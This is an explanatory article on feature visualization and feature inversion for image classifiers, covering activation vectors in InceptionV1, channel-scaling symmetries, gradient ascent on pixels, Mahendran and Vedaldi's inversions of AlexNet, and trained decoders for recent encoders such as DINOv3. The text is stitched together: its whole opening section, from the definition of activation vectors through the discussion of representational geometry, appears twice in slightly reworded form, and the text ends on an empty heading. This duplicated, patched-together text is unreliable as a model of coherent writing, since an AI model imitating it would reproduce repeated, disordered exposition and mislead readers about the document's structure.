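# Feature visualization of activation vectors: turning hidden-layer numbers into images

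## What an activation vector is and why its numbers cannot be read

Feature visualization is a group of methods for studying image-recognition networks by making pictures that chosen parts of the network respond to strongly. Such a network takes the pixels of a photograph, processes them through a series of intermediate stages called hidden layers, and produces a score for each category in a fixed list. Every hidden layer produces numbers, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them. Feature visualization works backwards from those numbers to an image. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) described the basic procedure and reported results on small greyscale pictures. The best-known systems came later, from researchers around Google Brain who published in the online journal Distill from 2017 onwards.

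### One photograph inside InceptionV1

Most of the Distill work uses one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (*Going Deeper with Convolutions*, 2014) built it for that year's ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and won. Their entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph, and its top five guesses missed the right category 6.67% of the time. A single network using one crop of each photograph missed it 10.07% of the time.

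*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses a network from 2014 "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". That is a good reason to choose it for a demonstration, but it also means that other networks may give less legible pictures.

The running example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy and a kitten. InceptionV1 receives it as 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Szegedy and colleagues subtract an average from these values, so zero represents average brightness rather than black.

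The first operation is a convolution. The network places a small window of weights (numbers set during training) over a patch of the image, multiplies each value under the window by the matching weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights at every position. Each such set of weights is a feature detector, or channel. After each convolution, a function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

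After three rounds of this, the result passes through nine larger modules, which the Distill articles call mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on to mixed5b. Each module runs windows of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. In mixed3a, for instance, 64 channels come from 1×1 windows, 128 from 3×3 windows, 32 from 5×5 windows and 32 from a branch that first takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods, for a total of 256. After mixed5b, the network averages over all positions and applies one last set of weights to produce 1,000 category scores.

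| Stage | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Category scores | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The grid gets coarser along the way and the list at each position gets longer.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the output of a hidden layer as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. Each cell represents a neuron and holds its activation, the number that one channel's detector produced at one position. In mixed4d, each channel has 196 activations, which form a rough map of where in the photograph its detector responded. An activation vector is the column of 528 numbers, one from each channel, at a single position. It holds everything that mixed4d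 computed about one place in the photograph, such as the puppy's left ear, and the layer has 196 of these vectors. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but each draws on a much wider patch of the image, so the patches overlap.

(The literature is loose with the word "neuron". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses it for a detector that runs on hundreds of patches, which is a channel in the terms used here.)

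### No unit and no names

Here is an invented activation vector, cut down to eight channels:

(0, 3.1, 0, 0.4, 12.7, 0, 0.9, 0)

From these numbers, we can tell that channels 2, 4, 5 and 7 responded at this position and the others did not, but little else. We can't tell whether 12.7 is a large value, whether channel 5 responded more strongly than channel 2 or just runs on a larger scale, or what channel 5 detects. When Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced their article, they gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as a typical finding of this kind and remarked that it is unhelpful even to experts.

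The numbers at the two ends of the network can be read. Each input number is the amount of one colour at a known pixel, and each output number belongs to a named category that people chose before training. The last layer produces a raw score of any size, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 categories, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits have no natural zero, since adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. But the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If one logit is 2 higher than another, its category is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable.

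Nothing fixes the meaning of a hidden layer's numbers in this way. Training adjusts the weights to improve the category scores, and any hidden numbers that lead to good scores are acceptable. Szegedy and colleagues attached two small classifiers to the middle of the network during training, at mixed4a and mixed4d, but these scored the same 1,000 categories and did not label any channel. Only the first hidden layer is a partial exception, because its weights multiply pixels directly and can be displayed as small pictures, which often look like edges. From the second layer on, the weights multiply other unnamed numbers.

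Better documentation could not supply the missing unit, because the scale of a channel can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose a channel in the next layer multiplies channel 5 by 0.2, so that the 12.7 contributes 2.54. If we multiply all the weights leading into channel 5 by 10, along with the constant that the channel adds to its sum, and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, channel 5 puts out 127 instead of 12.7. The next layer multiplies this by 0.02, so the contribution is still 2.54, and every photograph gets the same scores as before. This works because multiplying the input to ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes of this sort, including reordering: if we swap channels 2 and 5 and swap their outgoing weights to match, the output stays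 the same. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that the same holds for the channels of convolutional networks. So neither the size of the 12.7 nor its place in the list is a fact about what the network does with photographs.

InceptionV1's weights are fixed, so one can collect the activations of channel 5 over many photographs and learn whether 12.7 is unusually high for that channel. That comparison doesn't show what the channel responds to, and some channels respond to several different things. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that unit 55, a channel in mixed4e, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

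### Direction, length and angle

Single channels are awkward to interpret, so researchers often treat the activation vector as a whole and describe it geometrically. *Feature Visualization* defines activation space as all possible combinations of activations in a layer. Each channel is an axis, and each activation vector is a point. The space for mixed4d has 528 axes, but two are enough to show how it works.

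In a layer with only two channels, the activation vector at one position might be (3, 1). Its length is the square root of 3² + 1², or about 3.16. Its direction depends on the channels' relative values, and here the first channel responds three times as strongly as the second. The vector (6, 2) has the same direction and twice the length. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* interprets the length as how strongly the network detected something at a position, so the direction represents what it detected. *Zoom In*, a later Distill article, describes a direction as a linear combination of neurons, meaning a weighted sum of them.

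Two ways to compare vectors are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors channel by channel and adds the results, so for (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. It grows as the vectors' directions become more similar, but also as either vector gets longer, so replacing (3, 1) with (6, 2) doubles it to 12. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives 6 / (3.16 × 3.16) = 0.6 for the first pair and 0.6 again for the second. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Because of ReLU, activation vectors in InceptionV1 have no negative entries, so their cosine is never below 0, and a cosine of 0 means that they have no active channel in common, as with (3, 0) and (0, 2).

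Comparing activation vectors by the angle between them has the same problem with units. If we multiply the second channel by 10 and adjust its outgoing weights to compensate, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (3, 10) and (1, 30), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.97. Two patches that looked rather different now look almost the same, even though the network's output for every photograph is unchanged.

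Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far this can go in networks with one hidden layer. The changes they consider all consist of adding, duplicating or scaling channels. Using spare channels, they built small networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. They also found networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated tables. In their setting, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights determines the similarities, with each feature weighted in proportion to its contribution to the output. Their proofs cover much simpler networks than InceptionV1, but channels can be scaled in the same way in deep networks, and I know of no reason to think that ordinary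 training removes the ambiguity there.

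## What an activation vector is and why its numbers cannot be read

Feature visualization is a group of methods for studying image-recognition networks by making pictures that chosen parts of the network respond to strongly. Such a network takes the pixels of a photograph, processes them through a series of stages called hidden layers, and produces a score for each category in a fixed list. Every hidden layer produces numbers, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them. Feature visualization works backwards from those numbers to an image. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described the basic procedure and tried it on small greyscale pictures. The best-known systems came from researchers around Google Brain who published in the online journal Distill from 2017 onwards.

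### One photograph inside InceptionV1

Most of the Distill work uses one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, built it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and won. Their entry averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each photograph, and the correct category was missing from its top five guesses 6.67% of the time, compared with 10.07% for a single network with a single crop.

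*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses a network from 2014 "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". That makes the network a good choice for a demonstration, but other networks may give less legible pictures.

The running example is a photograph of a Labrador puppy and a kitten. InceptionV1 receives it as 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Szegedy and colleagues subtract an average from these values, so zero represents average brightness rather than black.

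The first operation is a convolution. The network places a small window of weights (numbers set by training) over one patch of the image, multiplies each value under the window by the matching weight, and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same weights at every position. Each set of weights is a feature detector, or channel. After each convolution, a function called ReLU replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

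After a few such steps, the photograph passes through nine larger modules, which the Distill articles call mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on up to mixed5b. Each module runs windows of several sizes side by side and stacks the results. For instance, mixed3a has 256 channels: 64 from 1×1 windows, 128 from 3×3 windows, 32 from 5×5 windows and 32 from a branch that first takes the maximum over small neighbourhoods. After mixed5b, the network averages over all positions and applies one last set of weights to produce 1,000 category scores.

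| Stage | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Category scores | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the output of a hidden layer as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. Each cell holds the activation of one neuron, which is the output of one channel's detector at one position. In mixed4d, each channel has a sheet of 196 activations, a rough map of where in the photograph its detector responded. An activation vector is the column of 528 numbers at a single position, one from each channel. It holds everything that mixed4d computed about one place in the photograph, such as the puppy's left ear, and the layer has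 196 of these vectors. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, but each one draws on a wider patch than that, so the patches overlap.

(The literature is loose with the word "neuron". *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses it for a detector that runs on hundreds of patches, which is a channel in the terms used here.)

### No unit and no names

Here is an invented activation vector, cut down to eight channels:

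(0, 3.1, 0, 0.4, 12.7, 0, 0.9, 0)

Channels 2, 4, 5 and 7 responded at this position and the others did not, but we can learn little else from the numbers. We can't tell whether 12.7 is a large value, whether channel 5 responded more strongly than channel 2 or just runs on a larger scale, or what channel 5 detects. In announcing their article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as a typical finding of this kind and remarked that it is not much help even to experts.

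The numbers at the two ends of the network have known meanings. Each input number is the amount of one colour at a known pixel, and each output number belongs to a named category that people chose before training. The last layer first produces a logit, a raw score of any size, for each of the 1,000 categories. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Logits have no natural zero, since adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. But the difference between two logits has an exact meaning. If one category's logit is 2 higher than another's, that category is e² (about 7.4) times as probable.

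Training does not fix the meaning of a hidden layer's numbers in this way. It adjusts the weights to improve the category scores, and the hidden numbers can be anything that leads to good scores. Szegedy and colleagues attached two small classifiers to the middle of the network during training, at mixed4a and mixed4d, but these scored the same 1,000 categories and did not label any channel. The only partial exception is the first hidden layer. Its weights multiply pixels directly, so one can display them as small images, which often look like edges. From the second layer on, the weights multiply other unlabeled numbers instead of pixels.

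Channel 5's output has no unit because its scale can be changed without changing the network's results. Suppose a channel in the next layer multiplies channel 5's output by 0.2, so that the 12.7 contributes 2.54. If we multiply all the weights leading into channel 5, and the constant it adds to its sum, by 10, and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10, channel 5 puts out 127 instead of 12.7. The next layer multiplies this by 0.02, so the contribution is still 2.54, and every photograph gets the same scores as before. This works because multiplying ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10.

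Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey changes of this sort in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Reordering is another such change. Swapping channels 2 and 5, and their outgoing weights to match, also leaves the output unchanged. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that the channels of convolutional networks can be reordered this way too. So neither the size of the 12.7 nor its place in the list is enough on its own to show what the network does with photographs.

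Because InceptionV1's weights are fixed, one can collect the activations of channel 5 over many photographs and learn whether 12.7 is unusually high for that channel. This doesn't show what the channel responds to, and some channels respond to more than one kind of thing. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

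### Direction, length and angle

Single channels are hard to interpret, so much of the research treats the whole activation vector as a point in a space. *Feature Visualization* defines this activation space as all possible combinations of activations. Each channel of a layer is one axis, so the space for mixed4d has 528 axes.

Suppose a layer has only two channels, and the activation vector at one position is (3, 1). Its length is the square root of 3² + 1², about 3.16. Its direction is given by the proportion between the channels, with the first responding three times as strongly as the second. The vector (6, 2) has the same direction and twice the length. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* interprets the length as how strongly the network detected features at a position. On that reading, the direction represents what it detected. *Zoom In*, another Distill article, describes a direction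 as a linear combination of neurons, which is a weighted sum of them.

The dot product and cosine similarity are two ways to compare vectors. The dot product multiplies the vectors channel by channel and adds the results, so for (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 3×1 + 1×3 = 6. It grows when the vectors point the same way, but also when either vector gets longer. Doubling (3, 1) to (6, 2), for example, doubles its dot product with (1, 3) to 12. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths. For (3, 1) and (1, 3) it is 6 / (3.16 × 3.16) = 0.6, and it is still 0.6 for (6, 2) and (1, 3). A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Because of ReLU, activation vectors in InceptionV1 have no negative entries, so their cosines are never below 0. A cosine is 0 only when the two vectors have no active channel in common, as with (3, 0) and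 (0, 2).

The geometry of activation vectors also depends on the arbitrary scale of each channel. If we multiply the second channel by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (3, 10) and (1, 30), and their cosine similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.97. The network still gives every photograph the same scores, but anyone comparing the vectors would now think two rather different patches were nearly identical.

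Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied this ambiguity in networks with one hidden layer. They considered changes that amount to adding, duplicating or scaling channels. Small networks with spare channels can compute exactly the same function even when their tables of similarities between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights determines the representational geometry, and each feature is then weighted by its contribution to the output. The proofs cover much simpler networks than InceptionV1, but channels in deep networks can also be rescaled without changing the function, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to remove the ambiguity.

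The axes, which correspond to single channels, are still somewhat special. In a network without ReLU, you could blend the channels in almost any proportion and undo the blending in the next layer. ReLU rules out most of these changes, leaving scaling and reordering. This fits loosely with the evidence. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, but less often than single channels do.

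### Changing the pixels

The numbers may mean nothing by themselves, but the network computes them from pixels, which people can look at. Feature visualization uses that relation in reverse. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights while the photographs stay fixed, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels until the activations at a chosen place in the network resemble a chosen vector. People can then look at the resulting picture. *Visualizing Weights*, also in Distill, likens such pictures to automatic variable names.

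A simpler method would be to search a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues considered this, but it was unclear how many photographs to keep and how to tell what they have in common, since perhaps only part of each one matters. They instead looked for the input that would activate the unit most, without limiting the search to existing photographs.

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel. Take a unit that has just two pixels, a and b, and computes h = 2a − b. At (1, 1), h is 1. The gradient lists how fast h rises with each pixel: 2 for a and −1 for b. A step of 0.1 along (2, −1) raises a by 0.2 and lowers b by 0.1, which gives (1.2, 0.9) and h = 1.5. Another step gives (1.4, 0.8) and h = 2. This is gradient ascent, and for this unit it could go on for ever, so Erhan and colleagues held the overall size of the input constant. In symbols, they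 looked for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

the input x that makes h largest among all inputs of length ρ. For the toy unit the answer is a picture in the proportions (2, −1), which are the unit's own weights.

In deeper layers the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one has to recompute it after every step, and the search may end on a picture that activates the unit more than similar pictures do but less than some very different one would. Erhan and colleagues tested for this on networks they had trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They started from random pixels nine times for each unit and were surprised that most of the starts led to roughly the same picture. In large networks trained on photographs, the basic procedure fills the image with noise, which later researchers reduce with constraints called regularisers.

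To visualize a whole activation vector, one maximizes the dot product between the target vector and the vector that the current picture produces. Suppose the toy layer has a second unit, g = a + b, and the target is (1, 3). The dot product is then h + 3g, which equals 5a + 2b. At pixels (1, 1), the layer produces (1, 2) and the dot product is 7. A step of 0.1 along the gradient (5, 2) changes the pixels to (1.5, 1.2), the activations to (1.8, 2.7) and the dot product to 9.9. The activation vector got longer but turned slightly away from the target, so its cosine with the target fell from 0.99 to 0.96. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore multiplies the dot product by the cosine, to give the angle more weight.

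The arbitrary units also affect the picture for a vector, though not the picture for a single channel, since whatever maximises h also maximises 10h. If the first unit is rescaled by 10, the same target becomes (10, 3) and the quantity to raise becomes 100h + 3g, or 203a − 97b, so the second pixel now has to go down instead of up. "Activation Atlas" reports that images often improve after whitening, a transformation that evens out how far activations spread in different directions, and notes that the reason is not fully understood. Whitening would cancel a rescaling like this one, which may be part of the reason.

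## Reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations

Feature inversion is the most literal way to turn activations back into an image. Researchers record all of a layer's activations for one photograph, then, without using the photograph, search for an image that makes the layer produce the same activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied this method to every layer of a large image classifier. A classifier should ignore differences that don't affect the category, such as lighting or viewpoint, and they wanted to see how much of the photograph remained at each layer.

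Their search starts from random noise and changes the pixels by gradient descent, which is gradient ascent with the sign reversed. Each step lowers a quantity called the loss:

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ R₁(x) + λ₂ R₂(x)

Here x is the image, σ is a fixed number that scales its pixel values up to those of a typical photograph, Φ(σx) is the layer's activations for the scaled image, and Φ₀ is the target. The first term is the squared distance to the target, divided by the target's squared length so that the same settings can work for layers with large or small activations. If the target is (3, 1) and the current image produces (2, 1), the squared distance is 1, the squared length is 10, and the term is 0.1.

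The other two terms are regularisers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weight. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its cost by 64, so this term mostly restrains extreme pixels. R₂ is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

R₂(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2)

The sum runs over every row i and column j, and β is usually 1. Suppose brightness climbs from 0 to 10 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 whether the change happens in a single jump or in five steps of 2. Because sudden jumps were penalized no more than gradual changes, Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in some reconstructions. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 20 for the five steps, so the search spreads the change out. This removed the spikes but also washed out edges. *Feature Visualization* criticizes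 this whole family of penalties for suppressing real edges along with the noise.

### What came back from AlexNet

The network was a copy of AlexNet, the classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Mahendran and Vedaldi counted each operation as a layer, for a total of 20, from the first convolution (conv1) to the 1,000 logits (fc8). The last few layers have no grid of positions, and each of their numbers can depend on the whole image. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted all 20 layers for 100 photographs from outside the network's training set.

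They measured the distance between the reconstruction's activations and the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two of the 100 photographs. An error of 100% would mean the reconstruction was no closer to the target than another photograph typically is.

| Layer | Chosen weight on total variation | Error at that weight | Error at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
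| conv1 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| conv3 | 5 | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| conv5 | 50 | 25.7% | 12.6% |
| fc6 | 50 | 18.6% | 12.4% |
| fc8 | 50 | 8.5% | 5.3% |

From conv5 on, the chosen penalty was 100 times heavier than in the first layers, because it made the images easier to make out. At conv5 this doubled the error. The error is a poor measure of how the picture looks, since it compares activations rather than pixels. With the chosen penalties, fc8 has the lowest error, yet its reconstructions are among the least faithful. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers look like the photograph but get fuzzier with depth, while those from fc6 onwards are arrangements of parts that resemble parts of the original.

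Mahendran and Vedaldi also matched only the central 5 × 5 positions of a layer and let the penalties blank out the rest of the image. For some layers, the reconstructed area was much smaller than the area that can affect those positions given the network's architecture. An activation vector may therefore describe a smaller patch of the image than the architecture suggests.

### Many images, one set of activations

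AlexNet and InceptionV1 both use max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small window and drops the others. Imagine a layer that does this directly to a 2 × 2 patch of pixels. Here are three patches, written row by row:

- 5, 1 / 2, 3
- 0, 0 / 0, 5
- 5, 5 / 5, 5

The layer outputs 5 for all three patches, so the patch can't be identified from the output alone. The matching term in the loss is zero for each patch, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With β = 2, their total variations are 30, 50 and 0. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the flat patch, even if the photograph contained the first one.

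ReLU similarly loses information, since it turns both −1 and −8 into 0. By fc8, the network has reduced the 154,587 numbers in a 227 × 227 colour image to 1,000, so there must be a great many ways to change the image without changing the logits.

For this reason, Mahendran and Vedaldi made several reconstructions from the same activations and compared them. For a photograph of a flamingo, the reconstructions from the last layers contain several flamingos, or parts of them, at various positions and sizes. All of these images produce nearly the same activations as the photograph, so the last layers can't be recording the flamingo's exact position or size.

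Similarities among the reconstructions are harder to draw conclusions from, because the penalties may have caused them. When Mahendran and Vedaldi lowered the penalty considerably, the activations still matched very well, but the images hardly resembled photographs. The set of images that produce nearly the same activations is evidently larger and stranger than the published examples suggest.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, found the same problem with ResNet50, a more recent classifier. Searches from three random starts matched the target about equally well but had little in common with the source photograph. Shu argues that a target only defines a class of images, and that the starting noise and the penalties select one of them. Shu instead works backwards through the network using its local behaviour on the original photograph, which ties the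 result to that photograph. This seems a reasonable way to investigate what a layer extracted from a particular image, but it can't be used on an activation vector without a source image.

### Matching a target and exciting a direction

Inversion looks for an image whose activations match particular numbers, whereas most feature visualization looks only for a strong response in a direction. Suppose the target is (3, 1) and an image produces (6, 2), which has the right proportions but is twice as large. The matching term for this image is 1, the same as for an image that produces (0, 0), so inversion treats it as a poor match. Its dot product with the target is 20, compared with 10 for an exact match, so it scores higher on a direction objective than the photograph that the target came from. Inverted images therefore tend towards the photograph, as far as the layer preserves it, while images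 made for a direction tend towards exaggeration.

The target can also be a vector that no photograph produced. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) looked for an image that makes the input to a classifier's last layer the zero vector. A direction objective could not express this goal, because the zero vector has no direction and its dot product with any vector is 0.

They wanted such an image for testing attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the output. A common test replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with something neutral, such as black or noise, and measures how fast the category's score falls. Picard and colleagues found that the choice of replacement changed how the methods ranked. The usual replacements also weren't neutral, since the classifier often confidently predicted a category for an image made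 up entirely of the replacement.

They minimise ‖f(x)‖², where f(x) is the vector that reaches the last layer. If the norm reaches zero, the logits equal that layer's biases. To keep x from filling with noise, they write it as a sum of wave patterns, fix the strength of each wave at its average over a dataset of photographs, and adjust only how the waves line up.

The resulting images differ greatly between models, so an image that is blank to one network may not be blank to another. Picard and colleagues report that their replacement removes information well while staying closer to the training data than the alternatives. But they measure closeness in the model's own activations. As they point out, an image whose activations are zero can't be further from the training data than the length of the shortest training activation vector, so some of this advantage comes from how they made the image.

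### Training a network to invert

A search has to start afresh for every image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, instead trained a second network, a decoder, to turn activations into images in one pass. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs, adjusting its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. Once trained, a decoder produced an image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with the 6 seconds reported for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

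The decoders' images are blurry because the decoders are trained to minimize squared error. Suppose two photographs are equally likely to have produced the activations, and a pixel is 0 in one and 10 in the other. A decoder that outputs 0 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50. If it outputs 5, the error is always 25. The best output is therefore the average of all the images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is. If the flamingo could have stood on the left or the right, the average has a faint flamingo on both sides. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the amount of blur as an indication of how much about the image a layer's activations leave undetermined. Their error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6.

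Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the highest layers lose colour and position, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and the rough placement of large objects even from fc8. I think both results can be right. If a change of colour barely affects the logits, an image with the wrong colours matches them almost perfectly, so a search that compares only activations does little to correct the colours. But a decoder trained to reduce pixel error can use even a faint trace of colour in the activations.

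However, some of the colour may not come from the activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale photographs. These decoders often got the colours of sky, sea, grass and trees right. They could only have learned those colours from other photographs.

In another experiment, AlexNet's weights were trained along with the decoder's, and the photographs could be reconstructed almost perfectly from conv5. Evidently, a layer of that size can hold the detail, and the original AlexNet lost it because it had been trained to classify.

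Getting sharp images requires a method that doesn't reward averaging over possible images. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes over-smoothed results to this averaging and trains decoders with comparisons based on deep networks' features. A more recent option is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) steered a ready-made diffusion model with the last grid of activation vectors from three classifiers. The model produces one possible input at a time, so its images are sharp, but their fine detail may come from the model rather than the activations.

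Neukirch and colleagues checked 10,000 of these images by running them back through the classifiers. The median cosine similarity with the original activation vectors was 0.40 for ResNet50, 0.61 for the newer ConvNeXt and 0.57 for the newer SwinV2. The classifier's top category was the same as for the original photograph 63%, 76% and 81% of the time, respectively. These matches are fairly loose, given how convincing the images look. When they averaged the activation vectors over all positions before generating the images, the cosine similarities fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and the top category matched only about a fifth of the time.

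### Reconstructions from current encoders

Most recent work inverts vision encoders, networks that produce activation vectors for other systems to use. Many are transformers, which split the image into square patches and keep one activation vector per patch at each layer. Searching for pixels that reproduce the activations can fail with these encoders. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that inversions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, were unstable and often ended as a single colour.

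Trained decoders produce better reconstructions. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for encoders whose weights they kept fixed. The training objective penalised differences in pixels, differences in the features another network computes from the images, and reconstructions that a separate network could tell from real photographs. They measured the results with rFID, which compares the reconstructions and the originals as two collections rather than image by image, with lower scores being better. The score was 0.49 for DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled photographs, and 0.16 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. SD-VAE, an autoencoder built specifically for reconstruction, scored 0.62.

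Reconstructions can have a good rFID even when individual pictures don't match their originals closely. PSNR, measured in decibels (dB), compares each picture with its original pixel by pixel, and higher is better. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report an rFID of 0.60 but a PSNR of only 18.93 dB (a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range) for the standard method of decoding only the final layer. Decoding the sum of the last 23 of the 24 layers of DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, gave them 27.03 dB (an error of about 4.5%) and an rFID of 0.18. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) tested the decoders released by Singh, Zheng and colleagues on other images and found a similar gap: 19.5 dB from the last layer of a smaller DINOv3, and 26.8 dB from the 23 summed layers.

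So a final-layer reconstruction can look like a good photograph and still be wrong. In an example from *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026), a decoder for DINOv2's final layer changed the colour of a hat. Generators that sample an image should do worse still on PSNR. For the pixel that is 0 or 10, picking one value at random gives an average squared error of 50, twice that of predicting the grey average. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) reports 16.86 and 14.33 dB for two generators steered with DINOv2 activations, though inversion was only a by-product of that work.

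*Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) measured the loss of detail across all 24 layers of DINOv3-L. Reconstruction PSNR fell from 40.95 dB at the first layer to 28.09 dB at the last, while the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer's activations rose from 6.5% to 83.6%. The decoders were fitted closely to a handful of images, so the trend is more informative than the exact PSNR values.

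Reconstruction quality depends on how the encoder was trained as well as on the layer's depth. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP, which learns only to match images with captions, with SigLIP2, which also learns to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested.

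They then used the decoder to study directions in activation space. From 1,024 photographs and copies with red and blue swapped, they calculated a single transformation, restricted to preserve lengths and angles, that turns a photograph's activation vectors into those of its copy. When they applied it to the activation vectors of new photographs, the decoder produced those photographs with red and blue swapped. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) similarly moves activation vectors along single learned directions and decodes the results. But a decoder trains only on activations from real photographs, and Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that its output may be implausible when an edited vector is far from any of those activations.

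## Optimising an idealised image for one activation vector

Inverting a layer uses all of its activation vectors at once and leads back towards the photograph that produced them. To learn what a single vector stands for, researchers look instead for a picture that excites the network strongly in that vector's direction. Erhan and colleagues supplied the core idea, gradient ascent on the pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made it work on a large photograph classifier in *Feature Visualization*, mostly for single channels. The Distill articles of 2018 and 2019 then adapted their procedure to whole activation vectors. It goes like this:

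1. Run a photograph through InceptionV1 and record v, the activation vector at one position of one layer.
2. Fill a small image with random noise.
3. Run that image through the network as far as the same layer, and record h, the activation vector at the central position.
4. Compute a score that rises as h points more strongly along v.
5. Compute the gradient of the score for the whole image, and change the image slightly in the direction that raises the score.
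6. Return to step 3, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The photograph is not used after step 1. The finished picture depends only on the few hundred numbers in v, the network's weights, the starting noise and any constraints on the search. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the 2019 atlas with the code library Lucid, runs this loop on mixed4c, where an activation vector has 512 entries. Each picture is 80 pixels square and takes 512 rounds.

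### Scoring length and angle

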